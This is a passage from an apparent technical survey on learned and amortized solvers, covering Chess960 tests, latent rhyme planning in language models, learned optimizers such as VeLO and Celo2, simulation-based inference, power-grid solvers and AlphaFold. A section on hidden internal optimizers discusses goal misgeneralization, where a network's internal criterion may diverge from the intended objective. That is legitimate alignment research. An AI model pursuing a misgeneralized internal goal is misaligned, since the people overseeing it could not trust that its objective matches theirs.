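Both results can be right because a rating measures strength relative to the opponents. Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, so shuffling the pieces barely weakens it, and the tournament shows most of the network's decline. Human players also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people get worse in Chess960 too, which would leave the network's position among them almost unchanged. They did not test this explanation directly, and they could not control who chose to play the network. The two Lichess ratings also come from different groups of players. The network's rank fell slightly, from above 48.5% of players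 to above 42.9%.

The tournament result is what we would expect if an amortized solver depends on its training distribution more than a direct optimizer does. But the player was fairly weak, and the grandmaster-level networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* might lose less in Chess960.

A third variant, Horde, also changes the objective. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde because its objective is checkmate, so the researchers used a version programmed with the right goal. The network received no such update. It came last in the tournament, but it won 31 of its 250 games as White and more as Black, where its tendency to capture pieces happened to suit the new objective.

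### Planned words in language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, but it could plan by choosing a later word first and then writing toward it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call this latent planning and set two conditions for it. The model's internal representation of a future word must cause it to output that word later (forward planning), and must also shape the words in between so that the future word fits (backward planning). Predicting the future word with a probe is not enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the output of a model that always writes the same word without planning.

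The simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". If the model is going to write "accountant", the next word has to be "an". The smallest Qwen-3 models tested, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose the more common "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

To find out why, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into features that people can interpret. They found that features for the planned word, such as "accountant", were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" in cases it had gotten right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had gotten wrong, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. This meets both conditions, but the plan extends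 only one word past the article.

Rhyming couplets test longer plans. According to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran the first study of this kind. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing the earlier words in the line to suit the new ending. The result is striking, but it rests on a small number of examples from one closed model.

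Later studies of open models disagree about how common this is. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal among them. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on lines with one rhyme and on lines with another, then added it to the activations at the end of a couplet's first line. The second line usually switched to the new rhyme, about as often as the model rhymed correctly without the intervention.

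To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from each second line and had the model supply it again without seeing the first line. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had made that rhyme more likely. Some of this effect could come from the poem's subject, since a line that follows one about night may well be about light even if the model didn't plan a rhyme.

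Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter comparison on couplets. They steered models toward a new rhyme, removed the last word of the resulting second line, and tested whether this line made the new rhyme easier to reach than the line the model would otherwise have written. With steering, the model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line. Larger models changed the rhyme successfully, so they planned forward, but there was little sign that they prepared the rest of the line for it. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific word that seemed to set up a short phrase, such as "in the night".

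The place where an experimenter intervenes also matters. The second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first line. Changing the model's representation of that word is a bit like giving it a different first line, and the model could respond without planning, by looking back at the word when it needs a rhyme. A representation at the line break is better evidence of a plan, because the line break has no sound to rhyme with.

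*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used probes to test 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could clearly predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But in ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

When Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme substantially, using the new one in up to 63% of its completions. Five attention heads, which copy information from the rhyme word to the line break, accounted for about 90% of that effect. In all the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was near zero, although replacing the activations at the rhyme word usually did change the rhyme. These models encode the rhyme at the line break but do not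 appear to use that encoding to produce the rhyme.

None of these experiments shows that the language models search. A model can hold one future word in its activations and write toward it without comparing it with others. The Claude example comes closest, since Claude switched to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". But the next-best association could replace the first without the model scoring either. These results resemble the earlier example of a navigation system with a stored route more than the competing paths in the Sokoban network.

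Training may explain part of this difference. Hanna and Ameisen point out that during ordinary training on text, a model that fails to prepare for a later word still gets the correct intermediate words from the data, so poor planning does little harm. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistakes, as the Sokoban network did whenever it pushed a box into a corner. They suggest that reinforcement learning could therefore favor planning more strongly in language models, but they did not test this.

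## Meta-learned optimizers outside their training tasks

Engineers build a learned optimizer's loop and supply its objective, so there is no doubt that it works step by step or about what criterion it uses. Researchers had to study the Sokoban network's weights to find out that it builds plans step by step, and its criterion is still debatable.

A learned optimizer is a small network that trains other networks. At each step it receives the gradient of the other network's loss, usually with running averages of earlier gradients, and outputs a change to that network's weights. An ordinary program applies the change, computes the next gradient and repeats. If y stands for the weights and f for the loss, the update is

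new y = old y − u(g, s; θ)

where g is the gradient of f, s contains the running averages and other information about the run, and θ contains the optimizer's own parameters. Setting u to αg gives ordinary gradient descent. Most designs apply the same small network to every weight separately, so one learned rule can train networks of any size.

Meta-training finds the update rule's parameters, θ. The rule trains a fresh network on some task for a number of steps, called the unroll length. A second training procedure then adjusts θ to lower the loss the network reached, and the process repeats with another network or task.

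A learned optimizer has the gradient of the user's real loss at every step and can run for as long as the user likes, so when it fails on an unfamiliar task, the fault must lie in the learned rule.

### What the learned rules contain

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained a separate recurrent network as the optimizer for each of four tasks: linear regression, minimizing a test function with a curved valley, a toy classification problem and recognizing handwritten digits. Each network received only the gradient as input. On its own task, each had a lower average loss over the run than three standard optimizers tuned for that task (momentum, RMSProp and Adam).

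Inside, they found mostly familiar techniques. Near the state where an optimizer settles at the end of a run, its calculation is almost linear:

new v = βv + αg

This is momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. At one stage of meta-training on regression, the learned β and α matched the best possible values for those problems.

The rules also limited their response to large gradients, which is called clipping. The regression optimizer hardly clipped, but the one for the curved valley clipped much more because gradients there are sometimes very large. The optimizers reduced their step size after several large gradients in a row. RMSProp and Adam have a similar effect through a different mechanism.

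Two of the four optimizers had learned a step-size schedule that runs whether or not training is making progress. When the researchers fed them gradients of zero, their internal states still drifted along a fixed path, and the step size rose and then fell along it.

These techniques are useful on many problems, but meta-training also sets their constants, such as the gradient size at which clipping begins. On a task with much larger gradients, a clipped rule would take steps of almost the same size whatever the gradient was. The attention layers trained on in-context regression had a similar weakness, because their step size suited only inputs with the same variance as the training inputs.

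### Schedules learned from short runs

Meta-training needs thousands of updates to the optimizer's parameters θ, and each update requires running the optimizer first, so researchers keep the runs short. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren et al., 2018) showed that short runs favour step sizes that are much too small for long runs.

A small example shows why. Suppose the loss is ½a² + 0.005b², which is steep in a and very gentle in b. Training starts at a = 0 and b = 10, where the loss is 0.5. The gradient for a has random noise with variance 1, as it might when each step uses only a few training examples. The table gives the average loss for two schedules.

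| Schedule | After 10 steps | After 300 steps | After 320 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.1 throughout | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Step size 1 for 300 steps, then 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Large steps move b quickly toward zero, but they also make the value of a fluctuate, which hides the progress in b. Once the steps become small, a fluctuates less and the loss drops. Meta-training on runs of 10 steps would choose the small step size, because the benefit of large steps comes later.

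Wu and colleagues found the same bias when training real networks. Meta-training on runs of 100 steps produced step sizes several orders of magnitude too small. In their mathematical model, the bias disappears if the gradients contain no noise or the loss is equally steep in every direction, but neither condition is typical of neural networks.

The example also shows a limit of the earlier lesson about checking the objective. Solver C accepted a step only if it lowered the loss, a rule that would have blocked the better schedule at the start. In noisy training, a good optimizer sometimes has to let the loss rise for a while.

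### VeLO

VeLO, a learned optimizer from Google (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), adjusts its schedule to the length of the run, which the user specifies in advance. Its meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and covered a wide variety of networks for images, text and other data. For each block of weights, a recurrent network takes the loss, gradient statistics and the fraction of the run completed as input, and sets the parameters of a tiny network that updates the individual weights.

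On 83 fairly small test tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned step size every time, and more than four times as fast on about half of the tasks, although nobody tuned VeLO for any of them. It also did well on some kinds of network that were absent from meta-training, including object detectors and networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. Other changes caused more trouble:

| What changed | In meta-training | Result |
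|---|---|---|
| Model size | Few tasks above 25 million parameters | Fell behind tuned optimizers above about 500 million; unstable at 8 billion |
| Run length | Up to 20,000 steps, later up to 200,000 | Got worse relative to other optimizers as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps |
| Starting weights | Always random | Loss jumped when VeLO took over a partly trained network |
| Kind of task | No reinforcement learning | A simulated four-legged robot walked worse than with Adam, or only stood still |

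Longer runs could make the result worse in absolute terms. In runs of up to about 150,000 steps, VeLO worked very well for training a network that predicts crystal energies, but a run of 200,000 steps ended with a higher loss. Continuing a finished run was also difficult. In tests on 620 tasks, letting the step counter run past the specified run length was the worst of the methods compared in 52% of cases.

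*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently compared VeLO with five standard optimizers at their default settings on four larger tasks. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on a task involving molecules, but on ImageNet photographs its loss was 0.105, against 0.047 for Adam.

The announced run length also needed tuning. On a task that predicts clicks on advertisements, VeLO reached the target training loss in time only when the announced length was 75% of the available steps. On the molecule task, it needed the full length to reach the target, because at 75% it settled too early on a poor solution. Rezk and colleagues concluded that VeLO's generality was in doubt, and with it the case for the compute used to meta-train it.

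### Giving the step size back to the user

Later work split the optimizer into parts to find out which ones generalize. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) first trained an update rule, then froze it and trained a separate scheduler that outputs one step size for the whole network. After 24 GPU-hours of meta-training, Celo outperformed VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of tasks it had not been trained on.

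Celo used only a few small training tasks but varied them by rescaling the weights. Instead of a network's weights w, the optimizer works with w/τ, and the network multiplies these values by τ before using them. The network's initial output is unchanged, but the gradients are τ times as large. With τ = 10, a given step size in gradient descent has the effect of one 100 times as large, because the network also multiplies every change by 10. Varying τ therefore trains the learned update rule on a much wider range of gradients.

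Celo2 goes further and removes the learned scheduler. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, trained only the update rule, which took 4.5 GPU-hours. The four training tasks were to classify digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday objects in images of 8 by 8 pixels. For each block of weights, the basic update is

new y = old y − η × u / rms(u)

where rms(u) is the root mean square of the rule's outputs for that block. If the rule outputs 3 and −4 for two weights, dividing by the root mean square gives about 0.85 and −1.13. If it outputs 300 and −400, the result is the same. An error in the overall size of the output therefore has no effect, and the rule only has to get the direction and relative sizes right. The user chooses η, the step size, and a schedule that reduces it to zero.

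This optimizer stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in meta-training. It also trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games, it scored about as well as AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores. Moudgil and colleagues put VeLO's model-size limit at about 600 million parameters, a little higher than Metz and colleagues did.

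The Celo2 paper attributes Celo's failure on large tasks to its learned scheduler. The step sizes chosen for Celo2 support this explanation. The best value was 0.000464 for a language model with 30 million parameters but 0.00002 for one with 1.3 billion, a 23-fold difference. A rule that had learned a single step size from tiny image classifiers would have been badly wrong for at least one of these models. Celo2's user instead finds the step size by trying several values and comparing the results, which is direct optimization on the new task. Celo2 therefore needs the same tuning as AdamW and gives up VeLO's goal of an optimizer that needs none.

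On the 30-million-parameter model, removing the rescaled tasks alone raised the final loss from 3.81 to 4.42, and removing the normalized updates alone raised it to 3.96. Adding normalization to a rule trained without it did not help (3.99), so the rule has to be trained with normalization to benefit from it.

The contribution of the learned part is less clear. The full version of Celo2 also uses AdamW for some weights and orthogonalizes the updates for the others, which stops a few directions from dominating an update. Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, orthogonalizes ordinary momentum instead of a learned update. In a comparison on a 124-million-parameter language model where this was the only difference in the update, the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. The learned rule transferred well from tiny images to text, but on this task it was hardly better than momentum.

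### Training on the late part of long runs

Even with a good step size, a rule can make small errors that build up. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, approximate the total error after m steps as a sum:

error after m steps ≈ Σ Cₙₘ × (error made at step n)

Here Cₙₘ describes how strongly a mistake at step n affects the state at step m. All the earlier mistakes therefore degrade the late steps. But ordinary meta-training starts every run from random weights, so it keeps training the rule on the early steps long after the rule handles them well.

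ELO saves the state with the lowest loss in each run, just before progress stops or the loss starts to rise. Most later runs resume from a saved state. Resuming from these states alone made meta-training unstable, because an untrained update rule performs very badly in them. ELO therefore starts by training the rule to imitate the direction and size of a hand-designed optimizer's steps, then gradually replaces imitation with the real loss. The whole procedure takes less than seven GPU-hours.

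Huang and colleagues applied ELO to Celo2 and to an older, simpler learned rule. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet for two types of network:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple learned rule | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Simple learned rule with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The simple rule improved greatly, which shows that its earlier failure came largely from how researchers had trained it. Some of the gain comes from imitating hand-designed optimizers, since imitation without saved states also helped a great deal. Celo2 improved less, but with ELO it outperformed AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters. Muon did best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their learned optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed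 ones.

Long runs may now be less of an obstacle than large models. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports that an optimizer meta-trained on runs of 160 steps continued to work for 100,000 steps on unfamiliar language tasks.

### Predicting a model or adapting one

Meta-training can also produce a network that doesn't run an optimization loop. In Howell's sine-wave experiment, such a network outputs a small specialist model in one pass, whereas MAML adapts a learned model with gradient steps.

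On waves just taller than those in the training range, the specialist's error was already much lower, at 0.003 against 0.74 for MAML after five steps. Normalized updates like Celo2's would have kept MAML's numbers from overflowing on the tallest waves, but the user would still have to choose a suitable step size.

When the frequency rose to between 1.2 and 1.5 times the training value, the specialist's error rose from 0.0003 to 3.8, while MAML's was 1.8. The training waves had differed only in height and horizontal position. The specialist's error fell from 1.84 with one point to 0.06 with three, which suggests that it learned to infer these two quantities. Learning to infer frequency would not have reduced its training error, because the frequency was always the same. MAML could adapt a little because its gradient steps reduce the error on the ten points whatever curve they come from.

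When Howell also gave the network points from the wrong wave, the error was 5.97, worse than the 4.14 from ignoring the points and predicting the average. The network produced a definite but wrong wave instead of one close to the average. For an unfamiliar frequency, a user could probably catch the problem by checking the specialist against the ten known points, but the network doesn't do this check.

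### Lessons for hidden internal optimizers

An optimizer inside a larger network could have the same faults as a meta-learned optimizer. Its step sizes might suit only the training problems, and small errors could build up if it ran for longer than it did in training. Finding that a network improves its answers step by step is therefore not evidence that it will solve unfamiliar problems, even if its internal objective is correct.

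Learned optimizers provide much less evidence about goal misgeneralization. Their gradients come from the user's loss, so the VeLO failures described above are failures of competence. When the simulated robot stood still, VeLO was stuck in a local minimum of the intended objective. A hidden optimizer has to rely on a criterion in its own parameters, and success with VeLO or Celo2 cannot show that this criterion matches the intended objective.

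The repair that worked for Celo2 is also harder to apply to a hidden optimizer, because someone must first find the quantity that corresponds to the step size. Celo2's designers knew exactly where the step size entered the calculation, so they could return control of it to the user. Taufeeque and colleagues made a similar repair when they multiplied the Sokoban network's weights by 1.2, but only after working out how that network extends its plans.

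## Fast solvers for simulators, power grids and proteins

Most fast solvers in science and engineering take in a dataset, a list of electricity demands or a protein sequence and output an answer. Unlike learned optimizers, they get no feedback from the user's loss while they run.

### Learning a posterior from simulations

Many scientific models exist only as simulators. A researcher can choose parameters θ, such as the growth rate of a tumour, and run the program to produce artificial data, but has no usable formula for the probability of the data given θ, which ordinary Bayesian inference needs.

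Simulation-based inference avoids the problem. Researchers draw many values of θ from the prior, simulate a dataset with each, and train a network on the pairs. The network takes in summaries s of a dataset, such as its mean and variance, and outputs a distribution q(θ | s). Its training loss is

E[−log q(θ | s)] = E[KL(p(θ | s) ‖ q(θ | s))] + constant

where KL is the divergence between the exact posterior and the network's answer. The constant does not depend on the network, so the exact posterior gives the lowest possible loss. After training, a single forward pass gives an approximate posterior for any new dataset.

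This amortizes inference for one simulator and one prior, and changing either normally means retraining. In *CogFormer*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) try to amortize inference across more models by training one transformer on three families of models of human decision-making, with different parameters switched on or off in each simulation.

### Data the simulator cannot produce

The training loss averages only over simulated datasets. Real data can differ from all of them because the simulator leaves something out or the measurements contain errors. The network still outputs a posterior for such data, but it has to extrapolate.

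*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) splits the amortization gap on the observed dataset into two parts. One is estimation error, which is large when training included too few similar datasets. The other arises when the simulator cannot produce data like the observed dataset. Concentrating the training simulations near the observed data reduces the estimation error but not the second part.

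One of the tests by Kelly and colleagues assumes that 200 numbers come from a Weibull distribution, a common model of lifetimes, with an unknown shape parameter. The summaries are the mean, the variance and the minimum. In the test data, 5% of the numbers come from a different distribution centred on −1. Weibull numbers are always positive, so no simulation has a negative minimum like the observed one. Kelly and colleagues took the correct shape to be about 0.789, which best matches the mean and variance.

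They combined two remedies. The first filters the simulations, keeping mainly those whose summaries are close to the observed ones. This doesn't bias the posterior, because a weight w(s) that depends only on the summaries cancels out:

w(s) p(θ, s) / (w(s) p(s)) = p(θ | s)

The second remedy is a noise model. It treats each observed summary as a possibly corrupted version of one that the simulator could produce, draws plausible clean versions, and averages the network's posteriors for them. Across 100 datasets, with 20,000 simulations for each, the results were:

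| Method | 95% intervals containing the right answer | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 1.01 |
| Noise model only | 30% | 5.29 |
| Filtering only | 17–19% | 0.40–0.46 |
| Both | 85–98% | 0.07–0.09 |

The ranges cover two ways of filtering. Neither remedy worked alone because the test contains two problems. One is the impossible minimum. The other is that the broad prior produces simulated variances spanning many orders of magnitude, and the extreme ones dominate training. Such simulations are common in practice. Kelly and colleagues mention a detailed model of a brain cell in which 99.98% of simulations had at least one undefined feature.

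Filtering loses part of the benefit of amortization, because it fits the network to one observed dataset. A researcher with a very different dataset would have to filter and train again. The noise model also needs enough uncorrupted summaries to determine the parameters.

### Good scores from a network that ignores its input

Another test in the same study shows why coverage can mislead. The data were time series of six variables, and one unknown was the noise level. Its true value was 0.1, and its prior was uniform between 0 and 1. The ordinary network's 95% intervals contained the true value in all 100 runs, but its average error was 0.40 and its root-mean-square error 0.49.

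The prior alone would give the same errors. Its mean is 0.5, which is 0.4 too high, and values drawn from it have a root-mean-square error of √(0.4² + 1/12), or 0.49. The network therefore seems to have perfect coverage because it learned almost nothing about the noise level.

Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, explain how training can get stuck in this state. In many systems, one network learns the summaries and a second turns them into a posterior. If a summary carries no information about some parameter, the second network learns to ignore it. The first network then receives no gradient that would make the summary informative, so the system keeps returning the prior for that parameter. With an ideal second network, the resulting loss is

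information in the data about θ − information in the summaries about θ

This state is a saddle point, which gradient descent leaves slowly. In a model that combines decisions with brain recordings, the estimates for two of the seven parameters stayed about as spread out as the prior for thousands of training steps, and the network began to learn them at a different time in each run.

Olischläger and colleagues detect such gaps by finding the combination of parameters that the summaries represent worst. They use reference estimates of the parameters to measure how strongly this combination correlates with the best matching combination of summaries. A correlation near 1 means that the summaries represent every parameter well. To close the gaps, they add a second loss that trains the summaries to predict the parameters directly. With this loss, the lowest correlation on simulated images of gravitational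 lenses, which have 17 parameters, rose from 0.61 and 0.73 for two types of network to at least 0.87. In a study of contacts between mice, most networks already had informative summaries, and the extra loss brought no consistent improvement.

Checking calibration alone would not reveal the problem. Over many simulated datasets, a 95% interval taken from the prior contains the true parameter 95% of the time, so a network that ignores the data can be perfectly calibrated.

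*Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (Deep, 2026) presents a more extreme case. It aims to predict a sampling distribution, which describes how far an estimate would fall from the truth if one repeated the whole experiment many times. A sampling distribution differs from a posterior, although the network also learns from simulated datasets.

An early version's predictions were as close to the true distributions as the simulation noise allowed. But the predictions did not change when Deep replaced the input data with random noise, and later with zeros. All the training examples from a given process had the same target distribution, so the network could score well by memorizing the target and ignoring the data.

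Deep's later version draws new parameters for every training example and uses a single random outcome as the target, so a constant prediction no longer gives the lowest loss. Deep also measures the correlation between predicted and true interval widths across datasets. A constant prediction scores zero, and the new networks scored between 0.95 and 1. Their 95% intervals had coverage between 94.7% and 95.2% on four problems where the bootstrap, the standard statistical method, is unreliable.

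A network that uses its input can still fail outside its prior. One of Deep's networks estimated the upper limit of a distribution from the largest of 200 observations. All its training data came from uniform distributions, which spread observations evenly up to the limit. Coverage fell to 10.3% when observations piled up near the limit and to 4.7% when they thinned out near it.

A short calculation suggests that the network had learned something like a formula fitted to the uniform distribution. For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the largest of 200 observations falls between about 0.00013 and 0.018 below the limit 95% of the time. In Deep's two other distributions, the median distances are about 0.00001 and 0.06. Applying the uniform rule to them would give coverage of about 10% and 7%, close to what the network achieved. Deep then trained a network on many shapes, including these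 two, and overall coverage returned to 95.5%.

### How closely prior-fitted networks match the exact answer

A prior-fitted network applies the same method to prediction, training on a huge number of synthetic datasets drawn from a prior over tasks. Given a new table of labelled examples and one unlabelled row, it outputs a probability for each possible label in a single pass. Its target is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of every task in the prior, weighted by how well each fits the table.

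Nobody can compute this target exactly for realistic priors, so Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, built a prior that is realistic but easier to handle. They kept the complicated input tables of a current system, TabICL, but generated the labels with small random neural networks. This let them approximate the right answer with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, using 24 chains for each task.

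The prior-fitted network performed almost as well as this reference. The gap depended on which dataset sizes were common in training. The network was least accurate on small datasets when all sizes were equally likely, and on large datasets when small ones were more common. Most of the gap came from a small share of inputs.

On real tables there is no reference answer, so Hülskamp and colleagues compared networks that they had trained separately. For K networks q₁ to q_K with average prediction q̄, and a true distribution p,

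average of KL(p ‖ q_k) = KL(p ‖ q̄) + gain from averaging

The gain is zero only if the networks agree. Suppose two networks assign the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their average loss is 0.65 nats, while the averaged prediction of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, so the gain is 0.14. If both networks assign 0.3, the gain is zero although both are badly wrong. Disagreement can therefore reveal errors without any labels, but only errors that the networks don't all share.

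Some disagreement persisted with more training data. The part of the error due to limited data shrank roughly in proportion to the number of synthetic datasets. But beyond about 10,000 datasets, the share of real test rows on which two small TabICLv2 networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Increasing the parameters from 1.5 million to 9 million reduced disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%. Hülskamp and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement concerns inputs that are rare under the prior and so contribute little to the training loss.

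Averaging the networks reduces this part of the error. An ensemble of eight full-size networks beat its average member on all 38 classification and 13 regression datasets in a standard benchmark of real tables. The networks also disagreed more on datasets unlike those the prior can generate, so disagreement is a useful warning sign. But agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because networks trained on the same narrow prior can all learn the same wrong rule. For example, several copies of Deep's network for uniform distributions might well have agreed on intervals that missed the true limit.

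None of these studies looked for optimization inside the networks, and closeness to the exact posterior cannot establish it.

### Power grids: suboptimal plans and impossible ones

Grid operators must repeatedly decide how much electricity each power plant should produce. In the optimal power flow problem, x lists the demand at every point of the grid, y lists the plants' outputs and the voltages, and f is the cost of generation. A learned solver is trained across many patterns of demand so that each new one doesn't have to be solved from scratch.

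The answer also has to obey constraints. Plants, lines and voltages have limits, and the power entering and leaving each point i must balance:

generation − demand = Σ VᵢVⱼ(Gᵢⱼ cos δᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin δᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over all points j, including i. V is the size of the voltage, and δᵢⱼ is the phase difference between the voltages at i and j. G and B describe the lines, so they change when the grid's layout changes.

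A simplified example, with invented numbers and no voltages or losses, shows the different ways a plan can go wrong. A city needs 150 megawatts. A remote plant charges $20 per megawatt-hour, but its lines can carry only 100 megawatts. A local plant charges $50 per megawatt-hour.

| Remote plant | Local plant | Cost per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | $4,500 | Optimal |
| 95 | 55 | $4,650 | Works, but costs 3.3% more |
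| 105 | 45 | $4,350 | Overloads the lines |
| 100 | 45 | $4,250 | Leaves the city 5 megawatts short |

Both impossible plans cost less than the optimal one, so a comparison based only on cost would rank them above it. A fair test has to report constraint violations separately from cost, and give both the average and the worst violation. If one plan in a thousand overloads a line by 100 megawatts and the others cause no overload, the average overload is only 0.1 megawatts.

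Small prediction errors easily cause violations, because the cheapest plan often runs a line or a plant exactly at its limit. Regression can also fail because the balance equation is nonlinear, so the average of two valid plans can be invalid, just as 2 and −2 are square roots of 4 but their average, 0, is not.

Now suppose demand in training was always between 40 and 90 megawatts. The best plan is then to buy everything from the remote plant, and a network that copies the demand makes no errors. If demand rises to 150 megawatts, the same rule overloads the lines by 50%. The line limit never affected a training answer, so the network could not have learned it from the solved examples.

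A change in the grid's layout can be worse. Suppose the network has learned the right plan for 150 megawatts, and the remote plant is connected by two lines of 50 megawatts each. If one line fails, the best plan becomes 50 megawatts from the remote plant and 100 from the local one, at $6,000 per hour. If the network's only input is demand, that input hasn't changed, so it still assigns 100 megawatts to the remote plant, whose remaining line can carry only 50. A direct solver would use the new limit as soon as an operator entered it. Adding the layout to the network's input makes the right response possible, but the network still has to learn it from training examples with different layouts.

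Good answers to this problem are weak evidence of internal optimization. For a demand of d megawatts, the best output for the remote plant is

min(d, 100) = d − max(0, d − 100)

A single standard neural network unit can compute the second term. More generally, if the costs and the grid equations are linear and the layout is fixed, the best plan can follow a set of linear formulas, each valid over some range of demands. An ordinary neural network can represent these formulas without comparing any plans.

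### Scoring a protein structure and finding one

Protein folding offers better evidence of an internal criterion. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape with low energy. In principle, a program could find the shape by minimizing the energy, but the energy is hard to model and the number of possible shapes is enormous.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold amortizes this search. AlphaFold 2 takes in the protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences. The alignment contains clues about the shape, because amino acids that touch tend to mutate together. Without the alignment, AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate.

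In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) suggested that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function, which scores how well a shape suits a sequence. By "energy" they meant any function that is lowest near the real structure, not necessarily the physical energy. In their explanation, the alignment locates a good starting region, and the later layers, which they called an "unrolled optimizer", then move the structure toward lower learned energy.

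To test this, they gave AlphaFold a sequence without an alignment and a candidate structure in the input normally used for structures of related proteins. They hid the candidate's own amino acids and most of its side chains. If AlphaFold has a criterion independent of evolutionary data, its confidence should be higher for better candidates. Their score multiplied two of AlphaFold's confidence measures by the similarity between the candidate and AlphaFold's output.

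They ranked thousands of candidates for each of 133 proteins. The average rank correlation with the candidates' true quality was 0.925, compared with 0.831 for a specialized network and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function of the program Rosetta. But AlphaFold could recognize good structures that it could not find itself. When it had neither an alignment nor a candidate, its own structures averaged only 0.408 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

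Roney and Ovchinnikov then searched more widely, using one copy of AlphaFold to generate candidate structures and a second to score them. They changed the first copy's input sequence by gradient steps to raise the score. This clearly improved the predicted structure for 50 of 123 proteins, although the search sometimes got stuck in poor local optima.

These results fit the hypothesis that AlphaFold learned a criterion for judging structures and uses it to optimize over a short range. The evidence for the criterion is stronger than the evidence for the optimizer. The experiments measured AlphaFold's confidence, which its developers had trained it to output, and did not show that the layers that build the structure use the same criterion. The researchers' program did the wider search, outside the network. Even if the hypothesis is right, the later layers improve a single structure, so AlphaFold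 would be an internal optimizer but would not search among alternatives.

The learned energy may also be reliable only near good structures. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) found that AlphaFold's scores correlated with how strongly various proteins bind to the protein LC8. The study took this as evidence that AlphaFold had learned an energy function, but concluded that the function is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its minima.

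### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Newer systems, called co-folding models, predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it. If they place the molecule by minimizing something like physical energy, the molecule should move away when its binding site is destroyed. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested this on AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

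They began with CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and made three versions in which every amino acid touching the ATP was replaced. The first used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains that held the ATP in place. The second used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that filled the binding pocket. The third used amino acids with properties unlike those of the originals.

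With glycine, all four systems still put the ATP in the same place. With phenylalanine, some moved it partly but remained biased toward the old pocket, and two left it entirely inside. Several predicted structures contained overlapping atoms, which any reasonable energy function should penalize heavily.

The CDK2 structure was in the systems' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on the protein MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a complex that was not in that data. Three of the four systems placed the inhibitor correctly in the original protein and kept it in nearly the same position after every alteration. The fourth never placed it in a good position.

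They also altered 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the positions that had been correct stayed the same. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, between 42% and 52% still matched the original position, compared with 78% for the unaltered proteins.

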